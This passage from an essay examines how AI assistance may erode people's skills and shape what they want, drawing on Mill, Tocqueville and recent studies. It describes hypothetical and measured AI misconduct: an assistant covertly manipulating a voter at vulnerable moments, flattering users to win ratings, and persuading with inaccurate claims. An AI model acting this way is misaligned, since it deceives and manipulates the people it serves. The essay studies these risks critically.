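People might use other AI systems as checks. Rost notes that weaker systems can partially oversee stronger ones, although people would then have to decide whether to trust the overseer. They could also put the same question to two powerful systems built by different companies. If the answers conflicted, people would know that at least one system was wrong, even if they couldn't tell which. Agreement would be less informative, because systems trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

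## How abilities fade when others decide

People might be unable to check a superintelligence because it is so much cleverer than they are. They could also lose the ability to check ordinary decisions because they have stopped making any. This loss of ability was Mill's main objection to the good despot. Unlike the objections about rank, freedom and secrecy, it is a prediction. If he was right, living under a kind ruler changes people in ways an observer could measure.

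### Mill's argument from practice

Having granted that the despot governs well, Mill asks what sort of people would grow up under him.

1. Under a despot, what ordinary people think about public affairs has no effect on what happens.
2. Very few people will think hard about something when nothing will come of it, or train for work that nobody will ever let them do.
3. Most people therefore stop thinking about public affairs. In time they know about them only as someone who has never held a tool knows about carpentry.
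4. People's sympathies also depend on what they do. Someone who has nothing to do for his country will stop caring about it.
5. So a good despot makes his people less capable and more selfish, however well he manages their affairs.

Mill expects some abilities to survive. Families would still run their own lives, a few scholars would still do research, and the bureaucracy would train its recruits in administration. But the public would lose its grasp of larger practical questions, and most people would turn to making money and amusing themselves.

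The fourth step rests on what Mill calls the "school of public spirit". A private citizen who takes a turn at public work has to weigh other people's interests and follow a rule other than his own preferences. A juror, for example, may have to acquit a man she dislikes. Mill concludes in the chapter *That the Ideally Best Form of Government is Representative Government* that taking part is useful "even in the smallest public function".

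The second step of Mill's argument is weaker than it looks, because people can think hard about decisions they have no part in, as football supporters do about team selection. A voter in an electorate of ten million also has almost no effect on the result, so by Mill's reasoning she shouldn't bother to study the issues, and many voters don't. The argument is therefore stronger for juries, parish councils and school boards, where one person's opinion can change the outcome, than for national elections.

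Mill concluded that a good despot does more damage than a bad one, because a cruel ruler keeps his subjects angry. He thought that the mild rule of Augustus prepared the Romans to put up with Tiberius.

Mill admits that a despot could avoid much of this harm by allowing a free press and elected councils. But the public would then form its own opinions, and the majority would eventually oppose him. He would have to give way and become a constitutional king, suppress the opposition, or face a permanent conflict that Mill expected him to lose. A despot willing to live with that conflict could still let his subjects exercise their abilities, so the argument from fading abilities is an objection to rulers who leave people nothing to do, not to unaccountable rule as such.

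Mill limited his argument to countries "at all advanced in civilisation". He worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and in *On Liberty* (1859) he defended despotism over peoples he called barbarians, provided that it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. The despotism was supposed to end once free discussion could improve them instead. His own argument counts against this exception, since people who have no part in public decisions get no practice in self-government. He could reply that a despot can educate his subjects, and he did think that any real education makes people demand control of their own lives. But then schooling rather than despotism improves them, and a ruler who benefits from keeping things as they are decides when they are ready. Mill's remarks about "Oriental" stagnation in the same chapter are prejudice and do not support the exception.

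### Tocqueville's kindly guardian

In *Democracy in America*, published two decades before Mill's book, the French politician Alexis de Tocqueville described a similar decline in countries that hold elections. Later writers call it soft despotism. Tocqueville said he could not find a name for it, because "despotism" and "tyranny" suggested something harsher.

Tocqueville imagines a crowd of equal, isolated people, each absorbed in family, friends and small pleasures. They live under a power that is "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It looks after their security, manages their main concerns and directs their work. It resembles a parent, but it tries to keep people in childhood instead of preparing them for adulthood. It seldom forces anyone to do anything, but it regulates life with small, complicated rules until even energetic people find it hard to act for themselves.

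The people elect this guardian, which comforts them. Tocqueville thought an elected guardian much better than an unaccountable one, but he didn't think elections would protect people's abilities. He argued that people who have given up managing their own affairs will not be good at choosing who governs them, and that they will eventually be unable to use their one remaining power, the vote.

Mill and Tocqueville disagree about where the damage starts. Mill thinks people decline because a ruler has excluded them from major public questions, though handling their private business preserves some of their practical ability. Tocqueville worries more about minor matters, because citizens have to obey on major ones only occasionally, while rules about minor ones obstruct them every day until they give up using their will. He also thinks the decline begins before the despot arrives, because people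 who have already withdrawn into private life are glad to have someone take over.

Suppose a town's residents used to sit on committees that awarded hardship grants, and the elected council now gives that work to an automated system. The town has no despot by Mill's definition, because voters can dismiss the council. Tocqueville would still see a loss, because residents have one less occasion to make a decision together. His remedies were voluntary associations, a free press, strong courts and local bodies made up of private citizens.

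### Whether people stop practising

Both writers relied on history and general observation. Their shared prediction has four steps, and researchers can look for evidence of each:

1. People who delegate decisions get less practice at making them.
2. With less practice, they lose the skill or never acquire it.
3. The loss spreads from particular tasks to political judgement.
4. People who have lost political judgement can't take the decisions back.

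Someone can use a tool and keep practising, so the first step is not true by definition. A cautious official, for example, could decide each claim herself before looking at the computer's recommendation. The first step depends on whether people do this when nobody makes them.

Many people use AI assistants mainly to get answers. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems and an AI assistant they could use however they liked. Afterwards, 61% said they had mainly used it to get answers, 27% said they had used it for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it. Participants earned the same however many problems they solved, so they had little reason to do the work themselves. Officials who have many files to clear by a deadline also have little reason to work through each one themselves.

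Doctors may also do less of the work without intending to. During a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when this software was on.

### Whether skills fade

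The best-known evidence for the second step also comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and hospitals judge them by the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced the software. They counted only examinations done without it, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

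Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Sánchez treats the study as an early signal and points out that it can't show whether the decline lasted, or whether the doctors had lost skill or only changed how they worked.

Pedersen and colleagues found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors had the software, while they used it, and after they gave it up. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. For inexperienced doctors the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations. The three inexperienced doctors with the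 lowest rates at the start did very few examinations in the last phase.

The two studies may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients in the same months, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using the software. If so, hospitals could reverse it by switching the software off, but this would be of little use to those that never do.

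The Norwegian trial is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The software had not improved the experienced doctors' results while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. And the trial included so few doctors that its results are consistent with a final rate for the experienced group anywhere between about 23% and 31%.

Even if the Polish result is right, patients could be better off overall. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which similar software raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. Suppose the software raises detection by 14 percentage points when it is on, and relying on it lowers detection by six points when it is off. A hospital then finds more adenomas in total as long as it uses the software in more than about 30% of examinations. This calculation is only an illustration, because the figures come from different patients, but it shows how an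 institution could have good reason to keep using a tool that makes its staff worse at working alone.

### People who never learn

The Polish doctors already had a skill to lose, but under a despotism that lasted for generations, most people would never have learned to govern. Experiments on learning are closer to that situation.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second used a tutor version that drew on input from teachers and guided students with hints (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*). A third had only ordinary resources such as textbooks. During practice, the chatbot group's grades were 48% better than those of students without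 AI, and the tutor group's were 127% better. When the researchers took the AI away, the chatbot group's grades were 17% worse than those of students who had never had it. The tutor version largely avoided this harm.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern among American adults after only ten to fifteen minutes. In three randomised experiments, some participants worked with an assistant based on GPT-5 and then lost it without warning, while the others worked alone throughout. Everyone was then given the same three problems to solve unaided, and could skip any of them.

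| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever using AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants with an assistant could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment they screened everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

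The skipping is closer to Mill's concern than the wrong answers are, since he feared that people would lose the energy to try as well as the ability to succeed. Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. Someone who has just watched a machine finish a task in seconds may find the same task more tiresome to do by hand. And someone who never struggles through a problem alone doesn't find out that she can. But they tested people immediately, so they can't determine whether the effect is gone by the next morning or grows with daily use.

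Two other works from 2026 suggest that AI's effect on skill depends on how people use it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, an experiment with logic puzzles, linked weaker learning to AI help that replaced people's own reasoning. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on a website that could not stop them from using AI. Two programmers there could submit equally good work even if only one had learned to do it. Contests that banned AI and supervised entrants in person seemed to admit programmers who used AI alongside practice and exclude those who used it instead of practising. The study did not randomise the programmers, so those who kept practising may have been more motivated to begin with.

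Ordinary statistics would miss this kind of decline. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that they record how workers use existing skills much better than whether new workers are acquiring any. A benefits office could look fully competent for years while its experienced staff moved towards retirement. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale. A town could test its own staff by having officials decide one claim in twenty before seeing the system's recommendation. With 1,000 claims a month, they would have 50 to practise on, and the town would have a record of how well they did.

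### Tools that teach

Some tools can strengthen people's abilities rather than weaken them. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 participants. Those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with under 2% for those who received none. In Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, doctors who had trained with detection software did better in their later colonoscopies than conventionally trained doctors, although the study covered only six people. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) reports that AI mentoring can help disadvantaged students manage their own learning if the AI is not allowed to give answers.

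These results show that help from a machine doesn't always make people less able, but they don't show that people will choose the kind of help that teaches. In the second fractions experiment, people who asked for hints did about as well later as those who had worked alone, but more than twice as many people had asked for answers. A school can insist on the tutor version because it exists to teach, but a council that buys software to clear a backlog wants answers, as do the claimants waiting for their money.

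### Which skills are worth keeping

Every division of labour makes people worse at something. Most people in rich countries can't shoe a horse or bake bread without a recipe, but they have used the time to learn other things. AI may free people in the same way. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described using AI to do work they couldn't do before. These were self-reports, and nobody tested what the developers could do alone, but the claim is plausible. Benefits officials who no longer added up income by hand could spend the time visiting claimants.

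Adam Smith explained how the division of labour makes a country rich, but he also worried about its effect on citizens. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he wrote that a man who spends his life repeating a few simple operations loses the habit of using his mind and can no longer judge his country's great interests. Smith was concerned about the loss of this judgment, which every citizen has to exercise, rather than about workers forgetting a craft. He wanted the state to pay for basic schooling as a remedy.

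In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that moral skills need practice just as manual ones do. People learn to be patient, brave or fair in situations that call for it, and technology can remove those situations. Her examples include military drones and robots that care for the sick. Someone who nurses a difficult parent may learn patience by doing so, and she loses that chance if a robot does the nursing. Vallor adds that technology could also improve moral skills, depending on how people design and use it.

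A benefits official who hears a claimant's story and has to decide whether it meets the rule is practising fairness, while one who signs the system's recommendation may not be. This example is the strongest modern form of Mill's point about public spirit. That point is harder to test than his point about ability, because researchers can count missed adenomas but have no comparable count of unfair or impatient acts. Officials can also learn the wrong thing from practice, since years of refusing claims might make them callous.

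### From tasks to politics

Even if people lose skill at the tasks they delegate, they may keep their political agency. A doctor who misses more adenomas can still vote, sue the hospital or stand for parliament. The third step holds only if skill at everyday tasks is linked to political judgement.

Some tasks directly teach skills that citizens need. A voter who can't follow a page of argument or work out a percentage will struggle to assess a budget, so the reading experiment bears on politics more than the colonoscopy studies do. Tasks can also help less directly, by building confidence. In *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970), the political theorist Carole Pateman argued that people learn to take part in politics by taking part in decisions elsewhere, above all at work. Someone who helps to set the shift rota finds that her opinion can change things, and becomes more willing to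 give it at a public meeting.

Surveys often find that people with more say at work are more active in politics, but this could be because confident people seek out both. In *Does Workplace Experience Enhance Political Participation?* (2008), the Swedish political scientist Per Adman tried to separate the two explanations by using surveys that questioned the same people more than once. He found no sign that experience at work made people more politically active.

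A later experiment is more favourable to Pateman. *Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority and justice* (2020), by Sherry Jueyu Wu and Elizabeth Levy Paluck, reports a study of 1,924 workers in 97 groups at a Chinese factory and an American university. Randomly chosen groups held a twenty-minute meeting once a week for six weeks, in which the supervisor stood back while the workers discussed problems and goals. The other groups kept their usual meetings. A month later, those who had held the new meetings were less deferential to authority in general and more willing to take part in political and family decisions. Much of this evidence is self-reported, and a month is a short time, but because the groups were assigned at random, the results can't be explained by confident people choosing the meetings.

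Mill thought that jury service educated ordinary Englishmen, so studies of jurors test his view even more closely. In *Civic Awakening in the Jury Room* (2002), John Gastil and colleagues compared people called as jurors in an American county. Those whose criminal jury reached a verdict voted more often afterwards than alternates and those whose trial ended early, even after the researchers accounted for how often each person had voted before.

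There is less support for Mill's claim that taking part makes people care more about others. Edward Greenberg studied plywood mills in the north-western United States whose workers owned and ran them. These workers had practised making decisions together, but the decisions were about how to make money for themselves. In *Industrial Self-Management and Political Attitudes* (1981), he reported that their outlook was closer to that of small business owners, with a belief in competition and limited government.

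All these studies concern people who gained a say or already had one. Mill's prediction is about people who lose their say, and losing it need not reverse the effects of gaining it. A worker might gain confidence from a new weekly meeting and keep it after the meetings stop. The effect also depends on what people hand over. Workers who let software set the rota give up the kind of decision that Pateman thought was educational, but they give up only arithmetic if the software just adds up their hours.

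### Taking the decisions back

The last step, in which people who want a decision back cannot get it, has the least evidence. In the experiments with AI, researchers removed the tool and measured how well people managed without it. They did not test whether people could take back a decision, which would require following an institution or a country for decades.

Former dictatorships offer a rough comparison. Francisco Franco ruled Spain as a dictator from 1939 until he died in 1975, long enough that most adults had never voted in a free national election. When one was held in 1977, nearly four in five eligible voters turned out, and Spain has been a democracy since. But Grigore Pop-Eleches and Joshua Tucker found in *Communism's Shadow* (2017) that people who had spent more years under communist rule were, on average, less supportive of democracy afterwards. Lost habits could explain this,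 but so could propaganda or the hardship that followed the collapse of communism.

Mill could say that neither case tests his claim, because neither ruler was kind. Franco's opponents got much of their political practice by organising illegal unions and strikes against him, and they would have had no such practice under a despot whom nobody wanted to resist. This is a fair reply, but kind despots are so rare that it leaves almost no historical evidence that could test the claim.

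A people can take a decision back even if only some of them are able to make it. Patients who can't find an adenoma themselves can still stop a hospital from using a program to do it, provided that some doctors still can. A people would need enough members who know how to do the work, and enough others who notice something is wrong and are willing to press for change. The first group can shrink because a government dismisses its experts, even if citizens remain just as alert. Tocqueville feared that the second group would disappear. He might have been more hopeful about Spain than about his imaginary nation, because the Spaniards could see French people voting across the border.

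## How advice and guidance shape what people want

People could keep all their skills and still never take back the decisions made for them, because they no longer want to. Whoever shapes people's beliefs and desires can determine what they choose while leaving every formal choice open to them. Agency includes forming one's own purposes, so people can lose part of it before they act.

Suppose a town is about to hold a referendum on clearing a wood to build 400 houses. Ruth has walked in the wood since she was a child, but she knows the town is short of homes and hasn't made up her mind. She asks an AI assistant how to vote, talks it over for a few weeks and votes for the houses. Nothing prevented her from voting against them, but whether she made the decision herself depends on what the assistant did.

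### Four ways to change a vote

The assistant may have persuaded Ruth with reasons. It told her that 900 families were waiting for a home and that the wood was a timber plantation only fifty years old, and it showed her where to check both claims. She could have disputed them or decided that they mattered less than the wood. If the assistant didn't withhold opposing arguments, she lost no agency by changing her mind, and she would have had less if she had voted without knowing these things.

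A nudge doesn't have to give Ruth any reasons. *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2017) takes its definition from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the term. A nudge is a feature of how someone presents a choice that predictably changes what people do, without forbidding any option or much altering their economic incentives. A cafeteria nudges its customers by putting the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. The assistant could nudge Ruth by listing the arguments for the houses first, or by showing her a sample ballot with "yes" already ticked.

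*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. Suppose the assistant has worked out that Ruth worries about money late at night and is easier to sway when she is worried. If it waits until eleven o'clock to tell her about a young family facing eviction, and doesn't mention why it waited, that fits the definition even if the story is true.

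The last possibility is an adaptive preference, a want that shrinks to fit what a person thinks she can get. The philosopher Jon Elster explained the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983) with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. If the assistant has told Ruth for years that the council always builds in the end, she may stop caring about the wood without weighing it against the houses. Elster distinguished this from the Stoic practice of deliberately training oneself to want less. One sign of adaptation is that the want comes back when the option does. If Ruth hears that the council would protect the wood and finds that she wants it to, that suggests she had only given up on it.

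### Nudges that learn

Yeung uses the term "hypernudge" for guidance that keeps adjusting to a person's behaviour, to data about her and to what everybody else is doing. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route, tracks where the driver goes and suggests another if she ignores the first. Yeung contrasts this with a speed hump, which slows every driver in the same way, including the driver of an ambulance. The driver using Google Maps can refuse every suggestion. Yeung distinguishes hypernudges from automated decision-making because the person being guided still makes the decision.

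A printed leaflet about the referendum has to open with the same argument for everybody. The assistant can open with the waiting list for Ruth and house prices for her neighbour, and if Ruth doesn't respond, it can try school places the following week. Yeung adds that one company can do this to millions of people at once. She also thinks that asking users for consent doesn't make the practice legitimate.

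Sunstein's main defence of nudging is that nobody can avoid it, because arguments and ballot options have to be presented in some order. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, replies that this uses the word "nudging" too broadly. Old cities that nobody planned still have layouts, but that doesn't make urban planning inevitable. Similarly, listing ballot options in some order is different from choosing the order for its effect on voters.

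Koralus also doubts that people are as easy to influence as popular psychology books suggest. He cites a 2022 analysis by Maximilian Maier and colleagues that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' preference for publishing positive results. This is more reassuring about nudges like the layout of a cafeteria than about AI assistants, because a system that tries a thousand versions and keeps the ones that work could still influence people even if the average nudge has no effect.

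### Influence that people can't see

In a companion article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum contrast manipulation with persuasion and coercion. An employer who threatens to sack Ruth unless she votes for the houses takes away her acceptable alternatives, but she knows what he is doing and can resent it, report it or lie to him about her vote. If the assistant manipulates her, she believes the decision was entirely hers, so she has no reason to resist. Susser and colleagues therefore think the deeper harm of manipulation is to people's autonomy, even when it also costs them money.

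One way to apply their definition is to ask whether the assistant could explain its reasons and still influence the person. It could if it said, "I mentioned the waiting list because I think it matters," but probably not if it said, "I brought this up at eleven because you give in more easily then." Nudges are harder to classify with this test. George Loewenstein and colleagues told people about a default before they made choices about end-of-life medical care, and reported in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015) that the default still worked about as well.

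The definition is harder to apply when nobody intends to exploit anyone. For example, a company might train its assistant on users' ratings, and the assistant might learn that flattery gets good ratings. The philosopher Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* (2021) that manipulation needn't be hidden and is a kind of carelessness, in which the manipulator wants a certain effect and doesn't care whether his methods help people see the reasons they have. His account covers the flattering assistant, but it also covers a great deal of ordinary advertising, and people will disagree about whether that is a flaw or a strength.

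### The contented voter

Ruth is pleased with her assistant. She says it understands her. She is glad she voted for the houses and would ask the assistant again. If somebody tells her she has lost something, she can fairly ask what it was.

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and puts everyone under something like a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for an adult who can't. He compares the people in its care to the "happy slaves" whom American slaveholders liked to describe. Some Northerners also remarked on how happy slaves looked as they worked and sang, but Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, replied that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook concludes that people without freedom can't be truly happy. But Douglass was correcting a factual error about slaves, which doesn't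 support so general a claim. Ruth may be as happy as she says, so an objection to what the assistant did has to hold even if she is.

Philosophers have looked for the basis of that objection in two places. Harry Frankfurt focused on what a person endorses now. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he pointed out that people have wants about their wants. An addict, for example, may crave a drug and wish he didn't. Ruth wants the houses and also wants to be someone who puts housing first, so on a view like Frankfurt's, her desire for the houses is her own. Frankfurt thought that how a person came to have a desire made no difference to whether it was their own.

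This test protects Ruth from people who claim to know her true self better than she does, which is what worried Berlin about positive liberty. But it gives the same result for all four versions of the assistant if she ends up endorsing her vote. It also favours thorough manipulators, because an assistant that changes what Ruth wants fails if it leaves her uneasy but passes if it removes the unease as well.

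In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman instead focused on how a want develops. He held, roughly, that a want is a person's own if she would not have resisted that process had she been paying attention to it. Suppose we show Ruth the assistant's records. She probably won't mind that it told her about the waiting list, and she may not care much about the ticked box, but she is likely to be furious about what it did at eleven o'clock. Christman's account distinguishes these cases where Frankfurt's doesn't, and it still lets Ruth decide which wants are her own.

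Christman's test has trouble if the assistant has also shaped Ruth's opinion of assistants. She might read the records and say that the assistant was kind to choose a moment when she was ready to listen. Christman requires that nothing has distorted her reflection, but then we need to know what she would say without the distortion, and we can't find that out by asking her. A want with a bad history can also become her own later. If Ruth is angry about the method, checks the facts elsewhere and still wants the houses, the want seems to be hers.

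Another approach is to ask what would have happened if the company behind the assistant had told it to favour the wood. Perhaps Ruth, with the same character and doubts, would have voted to save the wood and been just as pleased. If so, her contentment is no evidence that the decision was hers, because she would have been content with whichever result the company picked. Her own concerns have lost their influence over her vote, and we can say so without calling her unhappy or deluded. An assistant also fails this test if it knows good arguments on both sides but gives her only one set, even if all of them are true.

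Upbringing also shapes what people want. Ruth would have had different values in a different family and been equally attached to them. But she has met plenty of other people since childhood, and her parents can't choose her opinion on a wood now and change it again next month, whereas the assistant's owner may be able to.

Outsiders still need to be careful about saying that contented people have adapted to their circumstances. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water, who seemed to feel no anger about their condition until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently. The programme was also an outside influence, but it is easier to defend than Ruth's assistant because it showed the women an option they hadn't considered and left them able to reject it.

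### What people ask Claude to decide

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this kind of loss in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might tell her that the forest is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It might press her into ranking economic needs above nature, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks.

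A transcript seldom reveals what a person really values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A smaller Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Confirming a user's delusion counted as severe, as did a user's systematically handing over moral judgement. The ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a scale with four levels. Anthropic's own summary gives these approximate rates:

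| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but an assistant that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software.

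The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, and found them for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, typically when a user regretted sending a message that Claude wrote. They found no cases for value judgements, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because the method depends on users noticing the change and mentioning it in the same conversation. Ruth, for example, could not have reported a change in her values that she hadn't noticed.

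Users' approval at the time, at least as measured by a thumbs-up, is also a poor guide to whether an assistant has misled them. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. Approval was below average where people seemed to have acted against their own values, but partly because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to find such cases. People who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated the conversations highly.

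The study's first two authors did the work at Anthropic, which owns the data and used its own model to judge its own product. Outsiders can't read the transcripts to check the ratings, though the researchers published their prompts so that other companies could repeat the work. The results don't flatter Anthropic, which makes them easier to believe. The conclusion that users cede their judgement voluntarily and Claude merely obliges suits the company better. The conversations support this conclusion, since users kept asking things like "what should I do?" and seldom pushed back, but a company decides how its assistant answers such questions.

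Koralus would have the assistant question people more as Socrates might, to help them reach their own judgement. It could ask Ruth what she would miss about the wood and what she would say to a family on the waiting list. Questions can also steer people. The ratings suggest that many users prefer a verdict, so a company that wants their approval has a reason not to build the assistant Koralus proposes.

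### AI against expert persuaders

The Claude study can't show how far an assistant could change someone's views if it tried. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first posted in June under a different title, tested this in Britain. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

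| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by about four points. Among people who started out opposed to the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average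 gift by about 7p, and the AI by about 21p.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when a partner's claims were false.

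This makes it hard to say which of the four kinds of influence the experiment measured. The AI gave reasons, which looks like persuasion, and it is persuasion if more claims work because people are more likely to hear one that matters to them. But people may instead take a long list as a sign of a strong argument, and then the AI is exploiting a mental shortcut. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

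Most of the effect also faded. When the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the humans' effect. A campaign that gets one conversation with each voter would therefore want to hold it shortly before the election. But Ruth talks to her assistant every day, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or increase it. The participants were also paid to stay and talk, and the AI was instructed to argue for one side, which an ordinary assistant usually isn't.

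### Parties, newspapers and other advisers

Few voters have ever worked out their opinions alone, and relying on others can serve them well. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), the political scientist Arthur Lupia studied a Californian ballot with five competing measures on car insurance. Voters who knew little about the measures, but knew which ones the insurance industry supported, voted much like people who had studied them.

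Newspapers have changed votes on a large scale too. Several British papers switched their support to Labour before the 1997 election. In *Exploiting a Rare Communication Shift to Document the Persuasive Power of the News Media* (2009), Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz compared these papers' readers with similar people who read other papers, and estimated that the switch persuaded between 10% and 25% of the papers' readers to vote Labour. This suggests that many voters were already open to outside influence before AI advice.

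A newspaper, though, prints the same editorial for all its readers, so they know which side it is on and its rivals can answer it the next day. The Californian shortcut worked because everyone knew what the insurance companies wanted. Ruth's assistant advises her in private and may give her neighbour different advice, so the campaign to save the wood can't see its arguments or reply to them.

AI advice may also free people from worse influences. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that when people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI, their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. If Ruth would otherwise have relied on an angry neighbourhood forum, the assistant may well leave her better informed and more in charge of her vote. But in 2026 Costello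 and colleagues reported that language models can also convince people of conspiracy theories. So whether the assistant frees Ruth or misleads her depends on whoever sets it up, and she can't easily tell which it has done.

### One adviser for millions

If a friend talks Ruth into voting for the houses, that concerns the two of them. But when most of the country asks the same assistant, its advice can decide who governs, even if each voter loses as little agency as in Lazar's example of tiny shifts across an electorate.

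Suppose a million people are voting and advice persuades 2% of those who receive it. If they consult 1,000 different advisers with 1,000 clients each, every adviser wins 20 votes for the side it prefers. If the advisers lean one way or the other independently and at random, most of these gains cancel out, and the side that comes out ahead typically gains about 630 votes. A single adviser with the same persuasive power, consulted by all million voters, wins 20,000 votes for one side.

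Having several assistants to choose from helps only if they differ, and assistants from different companies may have similar leanings if they are trained on similar data. If users prefer assistants that agree with them, competition may also lead companies to offer assistants that flatter them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even when both sides of a contest can use the best systems, the companies that supply those systems could tilt the result by deciding which positions their models can be used to argue for.

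A dominant adviser also undermines elections as a check on power. Voters can't control the government if the government, or a company close to it, forms the opinions they vote on. If Mill's good despot gave every subject an excellent assistant, he could hold free elections and win every time. His subjects would be worse off than Tocqueville's voters under their elected guardian, because the despot would also have taught them what to want.

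Outsiders could find out whether an assistant steers people like this by posing as thousands of different voters, asking it about the wood and comparing the answers. No one could test a persuasive uncle this way. The answers would show whether the assistant gives Ruth and her neighbour the same facts and whether it leans to one side overall. Outsiders would have to keep testing, because the company could change the assistant the day before the vote.

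## Decisions for which nobody answers

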